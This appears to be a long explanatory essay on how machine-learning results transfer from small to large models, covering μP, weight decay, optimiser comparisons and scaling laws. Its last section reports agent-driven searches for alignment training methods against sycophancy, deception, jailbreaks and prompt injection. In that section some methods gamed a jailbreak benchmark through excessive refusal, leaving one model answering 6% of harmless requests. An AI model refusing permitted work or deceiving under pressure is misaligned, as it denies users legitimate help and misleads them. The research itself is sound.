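Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Yang and colleagues tuned them on a small network, used the μP rules to convert them for a large one, and trained the large network once.

In a translation test, researchers tuned a model with 4 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 40 million. For the same amount of computation, they could try 64 settings on the small model or 5 on the large one. They repeated the search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 when they tuned the large model directly. When they copied the small model's settings to the large one without the μP rules, training broke down.

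They then chose settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, by trying 256 combinations on a model with 13 million parameters. This search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. With the transferred settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for well-tuned published settings.

The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small model had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, so this was the same step in width as in the example above. The search took 350 runs on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 117 runs on 16 billion, while the full model trained on 300 billion. The cost of a run is roughly the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the search cost

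40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion)

or about 7% of the cost of the full run. The model's validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 when the researchers retrained it with the original settings.

Either of two other differences between the models could have affected the loss in that comparison. By mistake, the retrained model used a different method of representing word positions. The model with transferred settings also kept failing until the researchers switched it to more precise arithmetic, which the retrained model did not use. The researchers did not try other learning rates at full size, so the test can't show how close the transferred rate was to the best one. The evidence that it was close comes from smaller networks, where they tried a range of rates at every width and found that the best one barely changed.

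### What the theory adds

Developers can also extrapolate without any theory, by fitting a curve to results from several model sizes. With μP, they know which quantity should stay constant (the change in each unit's total) and which settings to adjust to keep it constant. They can also work out when the rule should fail, because each step of the derivation holds only under certain conditions.

Developers can also check an intermediate step. Yang and colleagues recommend training networks of several widths for a few steps and measuring how much the units' outputs change. If the changes grow or shrink with width, something is wrong. This check is much like Steel's comparative process tracing. Because a few training steps take little compute, developers can also briefly test the target itself, which Endo's group could not do with compactin.

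The theory had gaps from the start. The derivation assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps, but real language models train for many thousands of steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that the rule worked anyway. They also had no theory for transfer across depth, batch size (how much data goes into each step) or training length, but found that it generally worked in transformers above certain minimums, such as a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps. However, the best spread of starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks.

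They also could not explain why transfer saves so much computation. The best rate has to settle at a small width, while wider networks still reach a lower loss. If they didn't, there would be no reason to build the large network. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that a proof that the best rate eventually settles does not show that it settles early enough to be useful. It credits Hayou with such a proof in 2026, for deep networks that, unlike language models, are linear and use all their training data at every step.

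Yang and colleagues argued that μP was the only set of rules of its kind that would allow transfer across widths. Everett and colleagues found in 2024 that other sets of rules also work, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) confirms this. μP's success is therefore weaker evidence for its theory than it first seemed.

### The weight-decay challenge

In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue that the sums in the derivation stay aligned only briefly. They say that for the rest of training, weight decay makes networks of different widths behave similarly.

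That part is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. AdamW, the version of Adam that includes it, usually multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the decay. Dividing the learning rate η by 16 therefore also makes the decay 16 times weaker. To prevent this, the developer can multiply λ by 16, a method known as independent weight decay. Yang and colleagues had advised keeping the decay setting the same as width changes, which produces this weaker decay in the most common software.

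Several groups had already noticed that learning rates transferred well under μP only with independent weight decay. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) reports that with the version of weight decay usually implemented in software, the best rate did not transfer from the smallest model to larger ones. Independent decay did not always solve the problem, since at one fixed strength the best rate still changed with model size.

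Kosson and colleagues trained language models of five widths, from 128 to 2,048, on about 20 billion tokens each. The largest had about a billion parameters. If μP works, the best base rate (the learning rate before division by the increase in width) should be the same for every model. With independent decay, it was 0.008 at both the smallest and the largest width, and 0.016 at one width in between. With the usual decay, it rose from 0.008 at the smallest width to 0.064 at the largest, so a developer who tuned the smallest model and relied on μP would have trained the largest at an eighth of its best rate.

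With the best rate for each method, the largest models reached almost the same loss, 2.801 with independent decay and 2.798 with the usual kind. The advantage of independent decay was that a small model's best rate could be used on a large one.

### Why the alignment disappears

To explain these results, Kosson and colleagues look at relative changes, such as a change of 1% in a layer's weights or outputs:

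relative change in outputs = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio measures how well the latest update lines up with the layer's inputs, compared with how well the existing weights do. Under μP's assumptions, it grows as √n, where n is the network's width. It should therefore be about 45 at width 2,048, four times its value at width 128, so the relative change in weights should be four times smaller in the wide model. The researchers found that the ratio soon fell to about 1 at both widths. From then on, the weights of both models should change by the same percentage at each step.

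Weight decay determines whether a learning rate carries over to a larger network. Updates tend to make the weights grow while decay shrinks them, and after a while the two balance. The relative change in the weights then settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. When the network becomes 16 times wider, μP with the usual decay divides ηλ by 16, which makes the relative change four times smaller. The theory prescribes this reduction, but it is wrong for most of training. Independent decay helps by overriding the μP rule, keeping ηλ and therefore the relative change the same as width grows.

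The alignment disappears because developers calculate each step from a large batch of text. The derivation above used a single example, and the step's effect on that example was fully aligned. In a batch, the other examples also change the weights. An unrelated example affects the first about √n times less than the first affects itself, but the combined effect of B such examples grows as √B, so together they outweigh the first example's own effect by a factor of about √(B/n). These batches contained about a million tokens, so at width 2,048 the factor is √512, or about 23. The sum then behaves like a sum of random terms and grows as √n instead of n. Early in training, different examples change the weights in similar directions, so the original assumption holds for a short time.

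One experiment tests this account without weight decay, using an optimiser that holds the overall size of the weights constant and sets the relative change directly. In runs of 100 steps, the best relative change fell as width increased, roughly as μP predicts. In runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps, it hardly depended on width. This is good evidence that the original rule describes the start of training and that weight decay did not cause the rule's later failure.

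With independent decay, dividing the learning rate by 16 makes the first updates 16 times smaller, but their size relative to the weights then catches up. Kosson and colleagues compare this to warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. They tested the comparison by replacing the μP rule with warmup. With ordinary warmup over the first 10% of training, the best rate fell from 0.008 at the smallest width to 0.004 at the largest, and a longer warmup was no better. When they raised the rate exponentially, the best rate stayed at 0.008 at all three widths tested, though training was less stable at high rates.

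The challenge is limited by its experiments, most of which used AdamW and combined ordinary starting weights with the μP rule for learning rates instead of using the full set of μP rules. In image classifiers, independent decay also helped, but transfer was worse overall and extra warmup made little difference. Kosson and colleagues share Yang and colleagues' aim of making each layer's outputs change at a similar pace in networks of every width, but they disagree about what achieves this after the first part of training.

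### Replies and tests of 2026

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) replies directly to Kosson and colleagues. It reports that some very stable versions of the standard settings transfer reliably without any weight decay, and that adding decay does not make unstable versions transfer reliably. Weight decay did make the loss easier to predict across widths, but it reduced performance somewhat in very wide networks trained for a fixed number of steps.

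*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) also found transfer without weight decay. The best base rate stayed roughly constant under a μP-style rule as networks became both wider and deeper. This is weaker evidence against Kosson and colleagues than it may appear, because they argue that without decay the weights keep growing, which eventually makes the relative changes similar across widths. In their own runs without decay, transfer was partial, and the best base rate rose fourfold.

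*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* measures the alignment in its networks and adjusts the rule for scaling the learning rate with width to match. Learning rates transferred somewhat better than under μP, and the paper treats this as a correction to μP rather than a refutation.

The results on training length are harder to reconcile. Kosson and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, but developers often give larger models more. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) tested models from width 256 to 2,048 and increased the amount of text with model size. The μP rule kept the best learning rate roughly stable, but the best decay per step fell in proportion to 1/width. The usual software produces this decay when a developer divides the learning rate by the width. So the form of decay that spoiled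 transfer in runs of fixed length suited AdamW when larger models trained for longer.

Even this scaling is uncertain. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer*, an analysis by Bergsma and colleagues implies that the decay should fall with the square of the width. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 would then divide the decay by 256, rather than by 16 as it would if the decay fell in proportion to width. Preliminary experiments suggested that further corrections might be needed.

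Batch size seems easier to handle, at least in short runs. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that cutting the batch from 64 to 8 lowered the best learning rate from about 1.5 to between 0.5 and 0.7, and that the drop was the same at widths 256 and 1,024. A developer could therefore retune a small model at the new batch size and use the resulting rate for a larger one. But those runs lasted only 2,000 steps, a tenth as long as the main runs by Kosson and colleagues.

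To carry a learning rate between networks of different depths, researchers have tried changing either the network or the rate. In many deep networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, so more layers mean more additions. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) divides each layer's contribution by the increase in depth. In small image classifiers, this kept the best rate for each of three optimisers stable across depths, whereas it otherwise varied. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) instead lowers the rate in proportion to depth to the power −3/2, so doubling the depth cuts it to about 35%. In short runs on small images, a rate copied unchanged from a 12-block model to models of other depths was typically wrong by a factor of about 2. With the rule, the typical error was about 14%, and the training loss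 was lower at six of seven depths.

Transfer across depth has also worked in a less common form of training, where several copies of a network train separately between updates that combine them. In *DistP* (2026), a learning rate chosen for four layers stayed close to the best for networks up to 16 times as deep. At larger scale, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) carried settings to a model with 7.2 billion parameters trained on 143 billion tokens. It also found that learning rates chosen on models that are too small can be suboptimal.

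How well a learning rate transfers still depends on the optimiser. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that the best rate moved more with width under Muon, a newer optimiser, than under Adam. In one language-model test, the transferred rate still gave nearly the best loss because the loss changed little over a range of rates, so a rule can be good enough to use even when it misses the best rate.

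### When a rule works partly for another reason

If Kosson and colleagues are right, μP resembles the cancer drugs that killed tumour cells without needing their supposed targets. The successful tests remain good evidence for using μP on networks trained in similar ways. But developers lose their reason to trust it when training differs in a way the original theory treated as unimportant.

The choice of weight decay is one such feature, and warmup may be another. The two accounts also differ on what to expect from very large models. Under the original theory, the rule should become more accurate as networks get wider. Under the newer one, its accuracy depends on width relative to batch size, so a developer who increases both may never reach the conditions in which the original rule is correct.

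Past successes can hide this kind of dependence. Kosson and colleagues list several language models whose developers used versions of μP. If all the developers had also used independent weight decay, comparing their models could not show that the rule depended on it. The recommended check would not reveal the problem either, because it covers only the first few training steps, when the original assumption holds. Developers would need to compare how fast the layers' outputs change later in training.

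Developers can also test the rule without knowing which account is right, by tuning at two small widths instead of one. In the runs with the usual weight decay, the best base rate rose fourfold between widths 128 and 512, so a developer who tuned at both would have had reason to distrust the rule before training at 2,048. A layer of width 512 has a sixteenth as many weights as one of width 2,048, so this check takes much less compute than tuning the large model.

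But two small models can give the same misleading result if both train too briefly. In the 100-step runs, the best setting changed with width about as μP predicts, while in the longer runs it hardly changed. A developer who tuned only with very short runs could confirm the rule at every small width and still choose the wrong learning rate for a long run.

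## Optimisers and architecture changes: small-scale gains that shrink

Researchers often recommend a new optimiser or architecture change because it beat the usual method in several small models. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models, and few developers have switched, although many papers have claimed that a rival reaches the same loss up to twice as fast. Many of the claimed gains shrank when other researchers tuned AdamW more carefully or trained larger models.

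### A fairer comparison of optimisers

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers. They trained language models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, mostly on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

The researchers tuned each optimiser separately, starting from settings close to those its inventors had published. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no single change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of text, then retuned only the settings whose best values differed across the six. A full search for every optimiser at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted a formula to the smaller models' best settings and used the values it predicted.

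Speed-up is the number of training tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number another optimiser needs. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and the other optimiser needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. The best optimisers came close to 1.4 in the smallest models, and none exceeded it. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best speed-up was about 1.1. The largest models averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon, one of the fastest rivals, so the remaining gain in loss did not raise the average score.

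### Weak baselines and the effect of scale

Poor tuning of AdamW explains much of the difference between these results and the published claims. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in those settings made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those claimed for new optimisers. A comparison can also be unfair when every optimiser gets the same settings, because the best values differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

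The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 is harder to attribute to tuning, because Wen and colleagues tuned both sides of the comparison. But at 1.2 billion parameters they used a formula to predict the best settings, and they checked its predictions with a full search only for AdamW. There, the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the formula predicted worse settings for Muon, poor tuning of the largest models would explain part of the fall.

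*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* argues that errors of this kind probably explain most of the conflicting results. Its experiments used the same network shapes as Wen and colleagues, but set the learning rate by maximal update parametrisation and reduced the weight decay as width increased. Muon and two related optimisers, SOAP and Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size. This shows that poor settings could produce the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. It doesn't prove that they chose poor settings for Muon, because the two studies used different batch sizes and amounts of text.

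A weak baseline can also create a gain that shrinks with scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with many randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings gave a loss close to the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Bad settings therefore tend to hurt small models more. If researchers tune a new method but not the old one, the new method's lead may shrink as the models grow, even if its real advantage stays the same.

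Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared two ways of applying weight decay with the Muon optimiser. With shared settings, the newer way appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52. Tuning both lowered this factor to 1.03. As model size increased eightfold, the gap with shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte (a measure of loss). The gap after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051, so the untuned comparison had overstated the gain and reversed its trend.

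### How an unbroken record can mislead

Even with perfect tuning, a method can win at every size anyone has tested and lose at the next. Suppose researchers measure excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable. With N in millions of parameters, two invented methods give

A: 4.0 × N^−0.10

B: 5.0 × N^−0.12

| Parameters | Excess loss with A | Excess loss with B | B compared with A |
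|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.524 | 2.877 | 14% higher |
| 1 billion | 2.005 | 2.183 | 9% higher |
| 10 billion | 1.592 | 1.656 | 4% higher |
| 100 billion | 1.265 | 1.256 | 0.7% lower |
| 1 trillion | 1.005 | 0.953 | 5% lower |

The curves cross where 4.0 × N^−0.10 = 5.0 × N^−0.12. Rearranging gives N^0.02 = 1.25, so N = 1.25^50, or about 70,000. Since N is in millions, that is about 70 billion parameters.

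A laboratory that compared the methods at 20 sizes between 1 million and 50 billion parameters would see A win every time. Testing more sizes in that range would only add more misleading wins. The prediction intervals used earlier for stroke drugs would not solve the problem, because they treat the next setting as another draw from the same collection, whereas the next model would be larger than any already tested. The laboratory could see the danger by looking at the size of each win, because A's lead shrinks steadily from 14% to 4%.

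### Scaling laws as a third option

A researcher who notices such a trend can fit a curve to it and extend the curve to larger models. In machine learning, a curve of this kind is called a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The researcher chooses the other five numbers to match the results of smaller runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, and α and β set how fast the rest of the loss falls as the model and the amount of text grow.

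Fitting a scaling law is an option between counting successes and knowing a mechanism. It uses the size and direction of past results, so it can predict a reversal that nobody has seen. But it doesn't explain why the loss follows the curve, so it gives no reason to expect the curve to continue.

Small errors in a fit can also move a predicted crossing a long way. In the example, changing B's exponent from 0.12 to 0.125 moves the crossing from 70 billion parameters to 7.5 billion, and changing it to 0.115 moves the crossing to 2.9 trillion.

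Wen and colleagues fitted this form to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, with a loss of 2.573 against 2.571. That difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit on the runs used to make it, 0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW. With eight times as much text, the same fits predict a lower loss for Muon, 2.472 against 2.479. They are a good reason to test Muon on larger models rather than reject it.

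### Muon at larger scale

For the NVIDIA report *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, about 8 billion of them active for any one token. Trained on a trillion tokens of text, the largest model reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, even though the Muon run used batches twice as large, which usually makes training less efficient. The Muon version averaged 63.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 59.0% for AdamW, but scored lower on mathematics, with 80.8% against 84.0%.

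These results count against the idea that Muon's advantage generally disappears by 7 billion parameters. They don't directly test Wen and colleagues' prediction, because the network design and batch size were different. Khona and colleagues also set the learning rates by a rule that makes each optimiser's updates equally large, without tuning the rate separately for each optimiser, so AdamW may again have been a weak baseline.

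The answer also depends on whether researchers compare optimisers by training steps or by time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on diffusion transformers, which generate images and video. For the same number of training steps, Muon gave a lower loss at all four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step takes longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

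Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with Muon did better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with AdamW when pretraining used little text, but worse when it used enough. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models.

They also proposed a mechanism for the reversal. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and fine-tuning disturbs these scores. The right word is more likely to keep the highest score if its lead over the wrong words is large compared with the spread of their scores. Muon gave models the larger relative lead when there was little training text, and AdamW did when there was a lot. If this explanation is right, a developer could measure the lead before fine-tuning and get some warning of the reversal. The supporting proof covers only a single update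 in a much simpler model, and it compares Muon with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

Less is known about why Muon has an advantage. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a table and evens out the update so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) traces most of the gain to the feed-forward layers and two of the sets of weights in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. Using Muon only on those parts worked nearly as well as using it everywhere, at both 160 million and 700 million parameters. This result doesn't by itself predict how large the gain will be in a model 100 times bigger.

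### A failure that researchers traced to its cause

A serious fault in an optimiser can look minor in a small model. When Khona and colleagues used the standard version of SOAP with large batches, the loss of a 621-million-parameter model swung up and down early in training and then settled. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the same instability made training fail. Anyone who recorded only whether the small run finished would have counted it as a success.

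SOAP adjusts each update using statistics about recent gradients. To save computation, the standard version refreshes some of these statistics only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the current gradient when it does. Khona and colleagues suspected that the statistics were out of date during the fast changes at the start of training. Refreshing them at every step was not enough, but when the researchers also included the current gradient, the spikes disappeared and SOAP reached about the same loss as Muon. This is good evidence for their diagnosis, because removing the proposed cause removed the fault. The diagnosis also gives other developers something specific to check before they train a larger model.

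### Two scaling laws that disagreed

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to work out how developers should divide computation between a larger model and more text. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the amount of computation. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so with 100 times the computation, the model should be 29 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as much text under the first rule, while both should grow 10 times under the second. Lourie and colleagues report that developers who followed the first rule trained their early language models on too little text.

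Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to two choices by Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan's team studied mostly small models, and their parameter counts left out the embedding parameters, which connect words with the numbers inside the network. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study under those conditions, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

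The omission matters because these parameters make up much of a small model but little of a large one. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) gives both counts for a series of models. The models grow from 5.2 million to 902 million parameters by the paper's own count, a factor of 174, but from 0.33 million to 826 million by Kaplan's, a factor of about 2,500. Kaplan's count therefore made model size seem to rise much faster with computation than it did. According to Lourie and colleagues, the paper also listed the length of warmup and a failure to retune settings at each size as causes.

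More small experiments with Kaplan's method would have repeated the error and made the wrong exponent look better supported. The diagnosis showed which law to trust for large models without explaining why loss falls as models grow, so knowing how a measurement went wrong can be enough to correct an extrapolation.

Lourie and colleagues later found that the choice of count made little difference to how well a scaling law fitted their own models, and that tuning mattered far more. When they tried 4 settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave accurate predictions for models of up to 268 million. They still warn that small errors compound as a curve is extended.

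### Changes to the Transformer

The same problems affect changes to network design. Researchers proposed many modifications to the Transformer soon after its introduction in 2017, but developers adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a large number of these modifications in one codebase and compared them with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were small changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase.

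Errors in reimplementation are a possible explanation, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six groups replied, and all said it was correct. Narang and colleagues suspect that the original gains depended on details of the software and training setup, which would make those details unidentified moderators. But they used the same settings for almost every design, and settings that suit the standard Transformer may have put the new designs at a disadvantage. A weak baseline has the opposite effect and favours the new designs.

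Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes in models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the standard model three times with different random starting points to measure how much its benchmark scores varied by chance. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven were within the range of chance. Only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained after correction for the number of comparisons. Softpick raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by about 0.9 percentage points.

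At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. In part of each layer, it rescales the numbers after the calculation instead of before. Earlier theory had linked this arrangement to instability in deep networks, and the failures fit the pattern researchers would expect from that theory. Knowing this mechanism gave them a reason to distrust HybridNorm in larger models, although different training settings might have prevented the failures.

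The other results carried over better. All nine changes that Zhao and colleagues managed to train at 3 billion parameters had effects in the same direction as before. But the ranking of the apparent improvements changed, so the best change at one size was not reliably the best at the next.

### When loss does not predict performance on a task

Most scaling laws predict loss, but developers usually care about what a model can do. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, which raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points. Another change they tested raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered the score by 6 points. A developer who compared only the losses would have thought sigmoid attention slightly less harmful than the other change.

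Fitting a curve directly to benchmark scores often fails too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) re-examined models from earlier studies and found that performance scaled predictably on only 39% of tasks. On others, performance rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. Changing the training text, or the text used to measure loss, could also change the pattern, so a good fit in one laboratory did not guarantee a good fit in another.

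Lourie and colleagues are more hopeful about predicting a large model's abilities indirectly, by first predicting its loss. They rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same text have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when their designs differ. But Zhao and colleagues also used the same text for every model of a given size, and their models with sigmoid attention did much worse on tasks than their loss suggested. The finding may hold for changes in model size or learning rate but fail for some changes to attention, in which case developers who alter attention need to test their models on the tasks directly.

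## AI safety training methods found by automated search

Researchers who change an optimiser or an attention layer usually have some idea of why the change should help, but an automated search doesn't need one. AI agents propose training methods, try them and keep the ones that score best, much as researchers do with drugs in phenotypic screening. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten known faults in language models. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers checked whether the best ones also worked on new tests and larger models.

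The faults include sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong, and deception, which here means stating a falsehood under pressure despite answering correctly without it. They also include jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies, and prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing. For each fault, the researchers chose a publicly available model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had the fault and plenty of room to improve. Nobody had trained these models to be faulty, so the doubts about deliberately damaged models discussed in the next section do not apply here.

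### How the agents searched

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of published methods. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper describing a method and submitted the code. Another AI model checked that the code did not train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, it was used to train the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's scores and code before trying again.

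The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)

A model that starts at 0.50 and reaches 0.80, where 1 is perfect, has closed 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%, of the gap. The researchers combined the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean. For shares of 60%, 60% and 10%, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 33%, while the ordinary average is 43%. If any share is zero or negative, the whole score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

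### New questions, conversations and larger models

For each fault, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. It had to contain new scenarios or a new kind of task, but test the "same mechanism" as the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The researchers use "mechanism" to mean something like the circumstances that bring out the fault. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, and a method that fixes one may not fix the other. A good result on the hidden benchmark shows that a method works on new cases of a similar kind, and somebody had to judge beforehand which cases were similar. The Animal Rule requires a comparable judgement about which species will respond as people would.

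Some held-out benchmarks differed much more from the originals than others did. For power seeking, the agents optimised a model's choices in some text-adventure games, and the held-out benchmark used other games from the same collection. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark tested the model in a new role, as an agent using software tools.

The conversational audits used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns to try to bring out the fault. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

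The researchers tested transfer across scale by running the chosen training program again on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, without reusing the small model's new parameters. About three-quarters of the proposed methods train a model partly on its own answers, so a larger model would learn from different examples.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then compared several leading methods for each fault and used the one with the best held-out result in the audits and on the larger models. The chosen methods made the small models safer in almost all the audits. They also improved the larger models on the held-out benchmarks and in the audits.

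Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each fault, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is some evidence that a search can find working methods without expert guidance, though the agents had read the experts' published papers.

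### What happened with only one benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a version of the same study on Anthropic's blog, describes a search in which the agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

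The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents. Each team optimised a different benchmark and made progress on it. When the researchers tested each team's winner on the three measures the team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of the methods raised their scores by making the model refuse more. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would resist jailbreaks on a new benchmark too, but it would be nearly useless. A single test with harmless requests revealed this problem, which further jailbreak benchmarks would not have revealed.

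### An earlier search, with labels from a weaker model

A separate group, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had already tested whether methods found by agents transfer to new tasks in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels, many of which were wrong. This task stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

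The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. On the chat task, the models had to judge which of two replies was better. On the mathematics and coding tasks, they had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers measured success by

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model trained with the weak teacher's help, and the best accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it is trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the best is 80%, the student has recovered 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the best.

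In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on the chat task and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents then worked for five days and recovered 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

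The second method succeeded on chat and mathematics but failed on coding, so counting its successes on the first two would have led to the wrong prediction. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's own predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a new test, but the test is easy. A developer could measure the accuracy of those predictions on several new tasks and see whether the method fails where they are poor.

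### The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's systems for training commercial models. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat, well below the best. The trial therefore provides no evidence about how the best method would have done.

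The method corrects the weak teacher's labels before training on them:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, with several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the model favours one.
2. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong in different kinds of cases.
3. It combines the two by Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each label is correct.
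4. It trains the strong model on these probabilities, then uses the trained model to improve the estimates and repeats the process.

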